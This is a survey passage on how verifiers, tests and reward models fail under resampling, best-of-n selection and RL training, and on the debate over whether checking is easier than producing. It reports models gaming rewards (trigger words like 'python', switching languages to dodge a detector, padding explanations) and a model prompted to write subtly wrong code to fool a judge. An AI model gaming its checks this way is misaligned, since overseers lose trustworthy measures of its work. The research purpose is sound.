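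The sumcheck protocol shows how a weak verifier can check a calculation that it could never carry out. Take g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, and suppose the prover claims to know the sum of g over all four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The values are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the true sum is 11. Adding four numbers is easy, but with 40 variables there would be about a trillion. The protocol avoids the long sum as follows:

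1. The prover sends a formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), which is 3 + 5x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed sum: 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 4. The formula gives 23 there, so the prover now has to show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 23. It sends a formula for g(4, y), which is 8 + 7y, and the verifier checks that 8 + 15 = 23.
3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 10. It computes g(4, 10) = 78 for itself and compares this with 8 + 70 = 78.

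Now suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 18. It cannot send 3 + 5x, because the verifier would see that the values add up to 11. It has to send the formula for a different straight line, and two different lines meet in at most one point. If the verifier chooses x at random from p possible values, it hits that point with probability at most 1/p. Otherwise the prover must defend a new false claim in the next round, again with at most a 1/p chance of going undetected. The total risk is at most 2/p, or 40/p for a similar formula with 40 variables. In practice the arithmetic uses remainders modulo a very large prime p, so the risk is negligible.

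All this requires the prover to send its line before it learns which x the verifier will choose. If the prover knows that the verifier will choose x = 4, it can send 7 + 4x. The values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 11, which add up to the false sum of 18, and the value at 4 is 23, the same as on the true line. Every later check then succeeds. The GMP library had the same weakness, since a submitter could work out the bases before choosing a number.

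### Sound designs in faulty software

A proof of soundness applies to a check's mathematical design, but the software that users run may contain errors. The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for a verdict to be meaningful. For Miller–Rabin, it includes the source of random numbers, the arithmetic code and the computer. Proof checkers try to keep this base small by using a small kernel.

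Zero-knowledge virtual machines run a program and produce a proof that the output is correct, which others can check without rerunning the program or seeing its private data. There is usually no live verifier to pick random values, so the software computes them by hashing the messages so far, which gives values that nobody can predict without computing the hash. The guarantee then also depends on the hash function. A prover can also try many variants in private, so the N in the earlier bound becomes the number of hashes it can compute.

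To preserve the order of events after this change, the software must hash every value that affects a check before it derives the random values for that check. In *Unfaithful claims*, Sheoran and Wik found six systems that left some values out of the hash, so a dishonest prover could see the random values first and then adjust the omitted ones to fit. Sheoran and Wik could make the verifiers accept false statements, including that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample. The developers of all six systems had fixed the fault by March 2026.

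The protocols were sound. Sheoran and Wik attribute the repeated mistake partly to academic papers, which usually describe a live conversation where the prover has to speak before it hears the reply. The papers therefore often do not specify what the hash must contain. Honest use would not have revealed the mistake, because correct proofs still passed.

The implementation of a sound check therefore still needs testing. For Miller–Rabin with 35 bases, a reviewer needs to check whether the program draws all 35 at random from the full range after the number arrives, but doesn't have to estimate how often the test accepts a composite when the bases are properly random.

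### Is checking easier than producing?

Many hopes for supervising AI rest on a broader idea, that people can check work they could not have produced themselves. Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, used it to defend the strategy of OpenAI, where Leike then led alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The argument runs roughly like this:

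1. In many fields, evaluating work is easier than producing it.
2. Alignment research is probably one of those fields.
3. People can therefore make faster progress if AI systems do much of the research and people concentrate on evaluating it.

Leike supports the first premise with examples from mathematics, sport, shopping, employment and science. Solutions to problems in the class NP are quick to check, but most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. Spectators can tell who is winning a game they could not play well, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build.

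For science, Leike cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement is also not accuracy, since both committees may miss the same flaw. The result does show that reviewers can detect some real differences between papers in a small fraction of the time the research takes.

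John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objected to the general principle in 2022. Wentworth's reasoning also has three steps:

1. The intuition that checking is easier comes from problems such as solving equations or guessing passwords.
2. These problems are in NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.
3. The intuition therefore supports only a modest conclusion: where checking is easy, it is easier than producing.

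Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, for instance one that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

The first step of this objection is open to doubt, because Leike's examples come from shopping and employment rather than the theory of NP, and people can often recognise good work in everyday life. Wentworth answers that people tend to delegate tasks whose results are easy to check, so everyday experience is a biased sample. Leike's own list includes nutritional supplements, which fit this answer. Buyers cannot measure what is in them without a laboratory, and the market is full of poor products.

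The counterexample compares producing one program with checking all programs. A customer who wants a program that stops can avoid having to judge every program by accepting only those without loops or other repetition, or only those that come with a proof that they stop. Such a check never accepts a program that runs for ever. It rejects many good programs, but a supplier who knows the rule can write programs that satisfy it. A check can often be made sound in this way even where a perfect verdict is impossible, but it will produce more false negatives.

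Leike's premise fits best where a short piece of evidence is enough to prove a claim, whether or not the submitter is honest. One multiplication confirms that 23 × 89 = 2047, however hard the factors were to find. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a Sudoku, which may take a long time to solve but which anyone can check against the rules. A working attack proves that software has a security hole.

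Wei also describes a website like Instagram as quick to check, although it takes a team of engineers years to write. That is true of what a visitor can see, but not of whether the site leaks private data under unusual conditions. The claim that software has no security holes covers every possible input, so a list of successful tests does not settle it. Someone who wants to hide a flaw needs only one place, so the person checking has to look everywhere. Wentworth's objection is strongest here, and Leike largely concedes the point, warning that deliberately misleading work may be much harder to evaluate and that rewriting untrusted code may be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

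Theory can move a problem from the hard group to the easy one. For example, mathematicians can prove that a number is prime without testing every possible divisor. MIT's notes describe certificates, based on equations called elliptic curves, that reduce the claim that a number is prime to the same claim about a smaller number. A chain of these certificates ends at a number small enough to check by division. In 2020 Paul Underwood used this method to prove that a 40,000-digit number is prime. Some AI researchers try to do something similar for ordinary answers with prover–verifier games, in which one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. No comparable certificate exists for the claim that a research paper is sound or that a large program is secure in every respect its users care about.

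Even where Leike's comparison holds, a check may be unreliable. Reviewing a program may take a hundredth of the effort of writing it and still miss half the serious faults. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later traced a wider disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to whether checking is generally easy, which would make delegation viable almost everywhere. Saying that checking is easy is a stronger claim than saying it is easier than producing the work. If a user can tolerate some bad work, a check that merely takes less effort than doing the job may be enough to make delegation worthwhile. But if a single flaw could do great harm, the user needs to know how often the check would miss one that the submitter had tried to hide.

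## What many attempts do to an imperfect check

Repeated attempts can get wrong work past a check without any dishonesty or training. The harm depends mainly on how often the attempts are right.

### How much accepted work is right

Let p be the share of submissions that are right, β the share of right work that the check accepts, and α its false-positive rate. Out of all submissions, a share pβ is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)α is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted work that is right is therefore

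pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

Suppose a check accepts all correct work and 1% of incorrect work. If half of the submissions are correct, 99% of the accepted ones are correct. If only one in a thousand is correct, then out of 100,000 submissions the check accepts 100 correct ones and 999 incorrect ones, so about 9% of the accepted work is correct.

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a submission is right by β/α, which is 100 here, so odds of 1 to 999 become 100 to 999. For 99% of accepted work to be right at those starting odds, the check may accept only about one in every 99,000 wrong submissions. *Maestro Order* (2026), a design for software that coordinates AI models, uses β/α to decide how much weight each verifier gets. It relies on continually measuring the verifiers' accuracy, because accuracy on ordinary work may not last once submissions come from a process that aims at acceptance.

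People seldom submit work that is very unlikely to be correct, since most of them stop or ask for help when they cannot solve a problem. A language model usually answers whenever asked, so a user can run it thousands of times on a problem far too hard for it. If the model can never solve the problem, every answer the check accepts is wrong. If the check accepts each wrong answer with probability α, the chance that it accepts at least one of n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. When α is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500.

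These figures assume a 1% chance of a false pass on this particular task. An average of 1% over many tasks could also come from a check that accepts every wrong answer on one task in a hundred and none on the others. With such a check, 100 attempts produce a false pass on only 1% of the unsolvable tasks, the same as a single attempt. Most real checks fall between these extremes.

A user who doesn't know p can get a warning from the pass rate. In the one-in-a-thousand example, the check accepts 1.1% of submissions, hardly more than the 1% it would accept if all of them were wrong. When a pass rate is this close to the false-positive rate, most of the passes are probably false.

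### The ceiling on resampling

Resampling means drawing new answers until one passes. On a single task, an answer that passes on the hundredth attempt is exactly as likely to be right as one that passes on the first, because the model and the check have not changed. More attempts make it more likely that the user ends up with an accepted answer, but they do not make that answer more trustworthy. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, expresses this as a formula. If s is the chance that a single attempt passes, the chance of ending up with a right answer after n attempts is

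[pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)] × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, so the first factor is a ceiling that no amount of computing can raise.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the check and much larger sets of tests as the ground truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often than those by stronger models. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model they tried.

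Iyengar's measurements on HumanEval are compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, though they seem to show the opposite. Across 17 models, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar measured how much of the wrong work the tests accept, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured how much of the accepted work is wrong. If Vicuna-7B were right on 10% of its attempts and GPT-4o on 85%, the formula would give 88% right among Vicuna-7B's accepted programs and 95% among GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's share would be higher because it makes far fewer mistakes, even though each one is much harder to catch.

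Across a set of tasks, a program that first passes the tests on a later attempt is more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They treat 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance that an attempt is correct, and the other 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt then has a 16% chance of being wrong. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the chance is 42%, and if it comes on the third, 58%. The chance rises even though the model performs no worse on later attempts, because most easy tasks pass on the first attempt and nearly all the tasks that need a third are hard.

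The best number of attempts then depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the user in this example should stop after two attempts, because a third is more likely to produce a false pass than a right program. If it does twice as much harm, the user should stop after one. Stroebl and colleagues ran the same comparison on real samples from four models, assuming that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good. The best number of attempts was never above five, even though they counted computing as free.

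### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-n keeps the candidate with the highest score, which can come from good work, from an error in the candidate's favour, or from both. As n grows, the winner tends to have both better work and a larger error in its favour.

The table gives the calculated average true quality of the winner under three verifiers, assuming that the candidates' true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first verifier measures quality exactly. The second adds a random error with the same standard deviation as quality. The third is exact except for one candidate in 1,000, which is of average quality but contains something that makes the verifier give it the top score.

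| Number of candidates | Exact score | Score with random error | Exact score with a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With random error, on average half of the winner's score is luck, but quality still improves as the number of candidates grows. With the rare flaw, quality rises at first and then falls back to zero, because a large enough batch almost always contains a candidate that triggers the flaw. Someone who tested both imperfect verifiers on 100 random candidates would have a 90% chance of missing the flaw, and would then prefer the verifier that has it.

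Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), researchers at OpenAI, were the first to measure this kind of rise and fall carefully in language models. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so they treated a large reward model's preferences as the ground truth and trained smaller reward models on them. They then used a small model to choose the best of n answers. As n grew, the small model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the large model's score rose and later fell.

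They measured how far selection moves the output away from the model's usual answers by a distance d, where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The true score then followed the formula

R = d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The term ad is the gain from selection and bd² is the loss from selecting errors, so quality peaks at d = a/2b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 candidates and then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Because d depends on the logarithm of n, that sixtyfold increase moved it only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

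Larger reward models and more training data both gave better results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much selection a given amount of data can support. Let M be the number of human-style comparisons used to train the reward model, and let K be the same measure as d². In their experiments with newer models, the true gain grew roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever was smaller. Once K passes log M, further selection adds risk without improving quality, so each further useful step in K requires several times as much data.

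For answers that are simply right or wrong, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved what sets the limit on a single question. A user can turn any score into a verdict by accepting only answers above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both α and β. Let r be the value that β/α approaches as the threshold becomes as strict as possible. With many candidates, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches

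pr / (pr + 1 − p).

This is the earlier formula with the ratio r taken at the highest scores. If a model is right 10% of the time and r is 20, accuracy approaches 69%. It approaches 100% only if r is unlimited, for example because some right answers score higher than any wrong one. A verifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to r, since most answers in a typical test set have scores in the middle of the range.

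### An experiment with small programs

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) compared a verifier that runs programs with one that scores them without running them. Each task had a hidden program made of four operations, chosen from adding 1, subtracting 1, doubling, tripling, negating and squaring. A candidate program's true score was the share of eight test inputs on which it gave the same output as the hidden program. The execution-based verifier ran the candidate and reported this score. The learned verifier predicted it from the candidate's length and how often each operation and each pair of neighbouring operations appeared. For each task, it was trained on 1,000 random programs with known scores.

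Over 60 tasks, a single random candidate had an average true score of 0.079. When the execution-based verifier chose among more candidates, the true score of its choice rose steadily, reaching 0.831 with 2,048. That verifier measured the ground truth itself, so the rise is expected and shows how good the available candidates were. When the learned verifier chose, the true score peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 with 2,048, although the predicted score kept rising. The learned verifier's choices achieved 64% of the best possible score with 16 candidates, but only 13% with 2,048.

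Reddy M and Karmakar then tried to repair the learned verifier. In each of ten rounds, they drew 512 programs, ran the 32 it rated highest, added their true scores to its training data and refitted it. The average true score of each round's top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306. With an unchanged verifier, the average fell from 0.154 to 0.125.

Adding 150 labels for programs that the verifier had selected improved it more than adding 1,500 labels for random programs. The selected programs' mistakes are mostly the kind that let a program score highest among hundreds of candidates, and random programs rarely contain them. Relabelling also helped when a search repeatedly made small changes to one program and kept the highest-scoring version. With the unchanged verifier, the search got stuck within about 15 steps at a true score of 0.178. With relabelling every 25 steps, it reached 0.297, still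 far below the 0.869 it reached when programs were scored by executing them.

A larger replication, with ten operations and about ten billion possible programs, confirmed only part of this. With the simple learned verifier, the true score levelled off instead of collapsing, and was 0.191 at 256 candidates and 0.184 at 4,096. With a stronger learned verifier, which used 359 features of each program, the score was still improving at 4,096 candidates, though it reached only 59% of what was possible. Relabelling selected programs helped both verifiers. But on real Python programs, where one verifier had to judge many different problems, labels for selected programs worked no better than labels for random ones. Collapse is therefore one possible outcome, and a better verifier may avoid it for as many candidates as a user is likely to try.

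Reddy M and Karmakar also tested language models as judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote dozens of programs for each of 60 MBPP problems, and two models scored the programs without running them. The weaker judge's choices achieved 84% of the attainable score when it chose between two programs, but only 73% when it chose among 32. The stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, went from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

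### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which need different remedies. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise these mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart happens whenever a score is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is often not the best player. In the table, the verifier with random error has this problem, which lowers the quality of what the user selects but doesn't make selection harmful. A user who knows the size of the error can correct for it by discounting high scores, by half in the table's example.

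In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. The learned verifier for six-operation programs probably failed this way, because it had learned from random programs and the highest-scoring of 2,048 candidates is not typical of them. Relabelling selected candidates helps because it supplies data from the extremes. Data from the ordinary range do not show where the score stops tracking the goal, so discounting does not help.

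Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed noise can slow the gain in true quality but cannot reverse it, so their falling curves must have another cause. That cause could still be a different kind of noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are sufficiently more common than very high quality, then among the top candidates a higher score goes with lower quality. A user who sees a falling curve therefore knows that selection has gone too far, but cannot determine the cause from the curve alone.

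Causal Goodhart occurs when a score correlates with the goal but raising the score does not advance the goal. Stroebl and colleagues found that correct programs followed requested naming conventions more often than programs that merely passed the original tests. Following the conventions is therefore weak evidence of correctness, and a user could reasonably use it to choose between two passing programs. But a tool that renames variables to fit the conventions will raise a wrong program's score without correcting the program.

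Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who knows about the measure and games it, such as a forger who builds a composite number to pass a primality test with known bases. Adversarial use of a check can also produce regressional and extremal Goodhart. Reddy M and Karmakar compared deliberate deception with selection among honest attempts. When they instructed a model to write subtly wrong code that would fool a weaker judge, it mostly wrote correct code, which the judge underrated. But among 32 honest attempts at a problem, the judge's score for the most overrated program was on average 0.53 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is little evidence about more capable deceivers, but it shows that selection can find misleading work among honest attempts alone. Selection can only pick out mistakes a model already makes, but Egashira and colleagues found that training can make them more common.

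### When more attempts help

Developers use repeated sampling because it often works. In Iyengar's data, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct is right on 27% of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. With ten attempts it produces at least one right answer to 61% of the problems, and with thousands, to 98%. Picking out the right answers is difficult. Taking the most common answer gets only about 43% of the problems right, however many attempts the model makes.

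Repeated attempts help most reliably when p is large compared with α on the task. Suppose a check accepts all right answers and 0.1% of wrong ones, and the model is right 5% of the time. A user who picks one accepted answer at random ends up with a right one 64% of the time after 20 attempts and 98% of the time after 100. The chance of ending up with a wrong one stays below 2%. If the model is right only once in 10,000 attempts, the user ends up with a right answer 0.9% of the time after 100 attempts and a wrong one 9.5% of the time.

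Iyengar also proves that false positives can lower the chance of success by at most n × α, compared with a check that never accepts wrong work. With 20 attempts and an α of 0.1%, the loss is at most two percentage points. A small number of attempts is therefore fairly safe with a good check. With a sound check, even a very large number is fairly safe, because the designer can make α as small as necessary.

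Dorner and colleagues proved that, when a verifier scores answers, more candidates never reduce accuracy on a question if a higher-scoring answer is always at least as likely to be right as a lower-scoring one. The verifier with the rare flaw violates this condition at its highest scores, where a violation matters most.

Additional checks can lower α if they make different mistakes. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen AI judge with the majority of nine verdicts drawn from a pool of eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, it made almost no difference, because a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges.

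How strict the check should be depends on the number of attempts. On a set of real software problems, Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt through an AI verifier cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct solutions and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Rejecting a correct solution does little harm when another attempt is likely to be correct, so a user who makes many attempts can use a stricter check.

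A small trial may not show whether these conditions hold. On one arithmetic problem, Dorner and colleagues found that several verifiers performed almost equally well with up to three candidates but very differently with more. They proved that, in general, results with few candidates are compatible with both excellent and very poor results with many. A user who plans to choose among 1,000 candidates should therefore generate 1,000 for each of several problems with known answers, let the verifier choose, and count how often its choice is right.

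## What training against a check does

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, but training on a check's verdicts can make a rare mistake common.

### One training step

A widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one step into four parts:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, usually 1 or 0.
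3. The training program computes each answer's advantage, which is r minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and the verifier accepts two. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If one of the accepted answers is wrong, it still gets the same advantage as the right one. As Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. If the verifier gives all eight answers the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

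Rad and colleagues compare this process to natural selection, where types with above-average fitness spread. In their equations, a kind of answer the model never gives stays at zero, because there is nothing to reinforce. If the model never solves a problem, training on it can only reinforce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

### Random errors

Egashira and colleagues call a verifier's errors random if the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Errors are systematic if the chance also depends on something else about the problem or the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to exploit systematic errors, for example by using that word more often, but it cannot learn to exploit random ones.

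For random errors, one number determines the direction of learning. As before, let p be the share of answers that are right, β the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and α its false-positive rate. A right answer earns a reward of β on average, and a wrong one earns α. The difference is

J = β − α = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

Statisticians call this Youden's index. The average reward over all answers is pβ + (1 − p)α, which equals α + pJ. Subtracting this average leaves right answers with an expected reward of (1 − p)J and wrong answers with −pJ. Rad and colleagues then divide by the standard deviation σ and find that the share of right answers changes at the rate

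dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model gives some right and some wrong answers, so the sign of J settles what happens:

- If J is above zero, right answers spread until the model is almost always right. Errors only slow this down.
- If J is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the model does not systematically improve.
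- If J is below zero, wrong answers earn more than right ones and take over.

The rule-based MATH-500 checker described earlier has a J of 0.90, and the language model checker has a J of 0.50. If their errors were random, training on either would eventually lead to the same accuracy.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by randomly altering the verdicts of unit tests while training a small model to write Python. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero. But slower learning can still leave the model worse when training stops. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

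Some models can learn despite many random errors in their rewards. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, even though the theory predicts only a delay in that case because J is 0.4.

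### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

J can change during training if the verifier's errors are systematic. Suppose that on a hard problem, 0.1% of a model's answers are right, 1% are wrong in a way that the verifier always accepts, and the rest are wrong and rejected. The false-positive rate is then 1% and J is 0.99. If each round of training doubles the odds of accepted kinds of answer relative to rejected ones, then after ten rounds 8% of the answers are right, 84% are false positives, and the false-positive rate has risen to 91%. If the errors had been random, any wrong answer would have earned a reward only 1% of the time, and right answers would have come to dominate.

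Egashira and colleagues studied such errors by planting them in a verifier that was otherwise perfect. The problems were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can compute the exact answer. The models started with about 20% of the answers right and reached about 90% when they trained on the perfect verifier. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 problems per step. In separate runs, the altered verifier did one of the following:

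- accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones at random, 20% or 50% of the time
- rejected right answers that contained a certain formatting symbol, or that were in English
- accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the correct number
- accepted any answer that contained a chosen word or phrase

They sorted the results into four types by the model's true accuracy during training. In the ideal case, the verifier makes almost no errors and accuracy rises as it should. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it stops rising at a lower level. In a collapse, it eventually falls. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on new problems, with one attempt at each.

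| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected right answers with a formatting symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
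| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two trigger words had very different effects because they belong to different styles of answer. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something like Python code instead of a normal solution, then presented an arbitrary number as its output. Once nearly every answer contained a trigger word, nearly every answer earned a reward, so the verifier gave almost no extra reward for a correct sum.

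Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage. For each answer containing a trigger, they computed the advantage it would have had under the perfect verifier, then took the average. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases, including these four:

| Phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
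|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding the phrase "reason step by" taught the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had an equally poor conditional advantage but was rarer, and the model learned to answer correctly without it. In general, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and phrases with a positive one led to a plateau.

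The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these results. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained against it ended up worse. They probably learned to guess consistently too high or too low. The verifier that rejected right answers in English had a false-negative rate near 100% at first, but it only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

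A verifier's error also does no harm if the model never triggers it. An instruction-tuned model, one already trained to follow requests, never wrote "python" during training and learned as well as it did with a perfect verifier. The original models did not learn to exploit the error either when the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, because right answers always earned a reward.

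When the perfect verifier was used on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent collapse, Egashira and colleagues had to use it on every second step, and even then the trigger usually remained in the answers. They found the same overall pattern in repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter model, but only on this one arithmetic task with planted errors.

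### Reported and true scores

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic flaws on a task where the true score could still be computed. The model had to explain the decisions of policy gates, which are programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions. A gate takes ten features as input, such as the agent's level of authorisation and the tool it wants to use. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The exact verifier gives the highest score to explanations that cite those features and no others.

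Arunkumar and colleagues trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model on the exact verifier and on several degraded versions. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

| Verifier | What it rewarded | Reported score after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Citing the features that mattered and no others | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| Outcome-only | Stating the right decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
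| Sufficiency | Citing enough features to settle the decision | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Recall-only | Citing the features that mattered, with no penalty for extra ones | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Noisy | As exact, but misreading each feature 15% of the time | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| Outdated | As exact, but for a gate with one rule missing | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| AI judge | As exact, but with a language model reading the explanation | 1.000 | 0.865 |

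The reported scores come from cases used in training and the true scores come from 96 cases with new gates, so the exact verifier's two scores differ. The table shows the first run where there were two.

Three of the verifiers gave perfect scores to models that had become worse. The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers did not penalise extra features, so the models learned to pad their explanations. In one example, a model cited eight features when three had determined the decision. With the outcome-only verifier, nearly every answer stated the right decision and earned the same reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing.

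The outdated verifier gave a low score, but training against it produced a good model. GRPO-style training compares answers within a group, so a verifier can score every answer too low without doing harm, as long as it usually ranks better answers above worse ones. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The outcome-only verifier did so 50% of the time, the sufficiency verifier 21%, and the AI judge 9%.

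These ranking errors helped predict which verifiers would cause trouble. For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that tended to score explanations too high did more damage than those that tended to score them too low. Egashira and colleagues had found that an initial error rate was a poor guide, but this audit used test explanations written to include padding and other faults, whether or not the model was already producing those faults.

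Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and another model. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten further runs, and in seven of them the damage was more than twice its standard error. But the damage was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiments, and they could not explain the difference. Their formula for predicting the size of the damage did not work for the new runs.

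### Why studies seem to disagree

Some of the 58 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while others find that errors ruin training. Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the results by distinguishing between kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that it cannot exploit do gradual or limited damage.

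Plesner and colleagues flipped every verdict in up to 15% of the groups of answers, and the model lost less than two points. When Zhu and Kang replaced the correct answer to every problem in the key with the model's own wrong answer, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 9 points. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on an AI judge that accepted certain empty phrases, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

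Tests that accept wrong programs do not always harm training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 of the MBPP programming tasks. One group trained on the original, weaker tests, about three per task, and the other on about a hundred newer tests per task. After 400 steps, the weaker tests had inflated the main model's reward by 8.4 percentage points. On new tasks, models trained on the weaker tests scored only 0.2 points lower than those trained on the newer tests, and the results make a gap above 0.75 points unlikely.

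Almost half of the rewards that Zhang counted as false positives went to programs with real bugs, so this result was not due to the weak tests making only harmless mistakes. But the share of false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different. A likely explanation is that a bug that one task's tests miss is no use on the next task, whereas "python" worked on every sum. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of this size and short training runs.

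Training conditions explain some of the remaining disagreement. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Random errors in the check weaken the reward, so the penalty can make the model level off at a lower accuracy than it would with an error-free check. Longer training may not close that gap.

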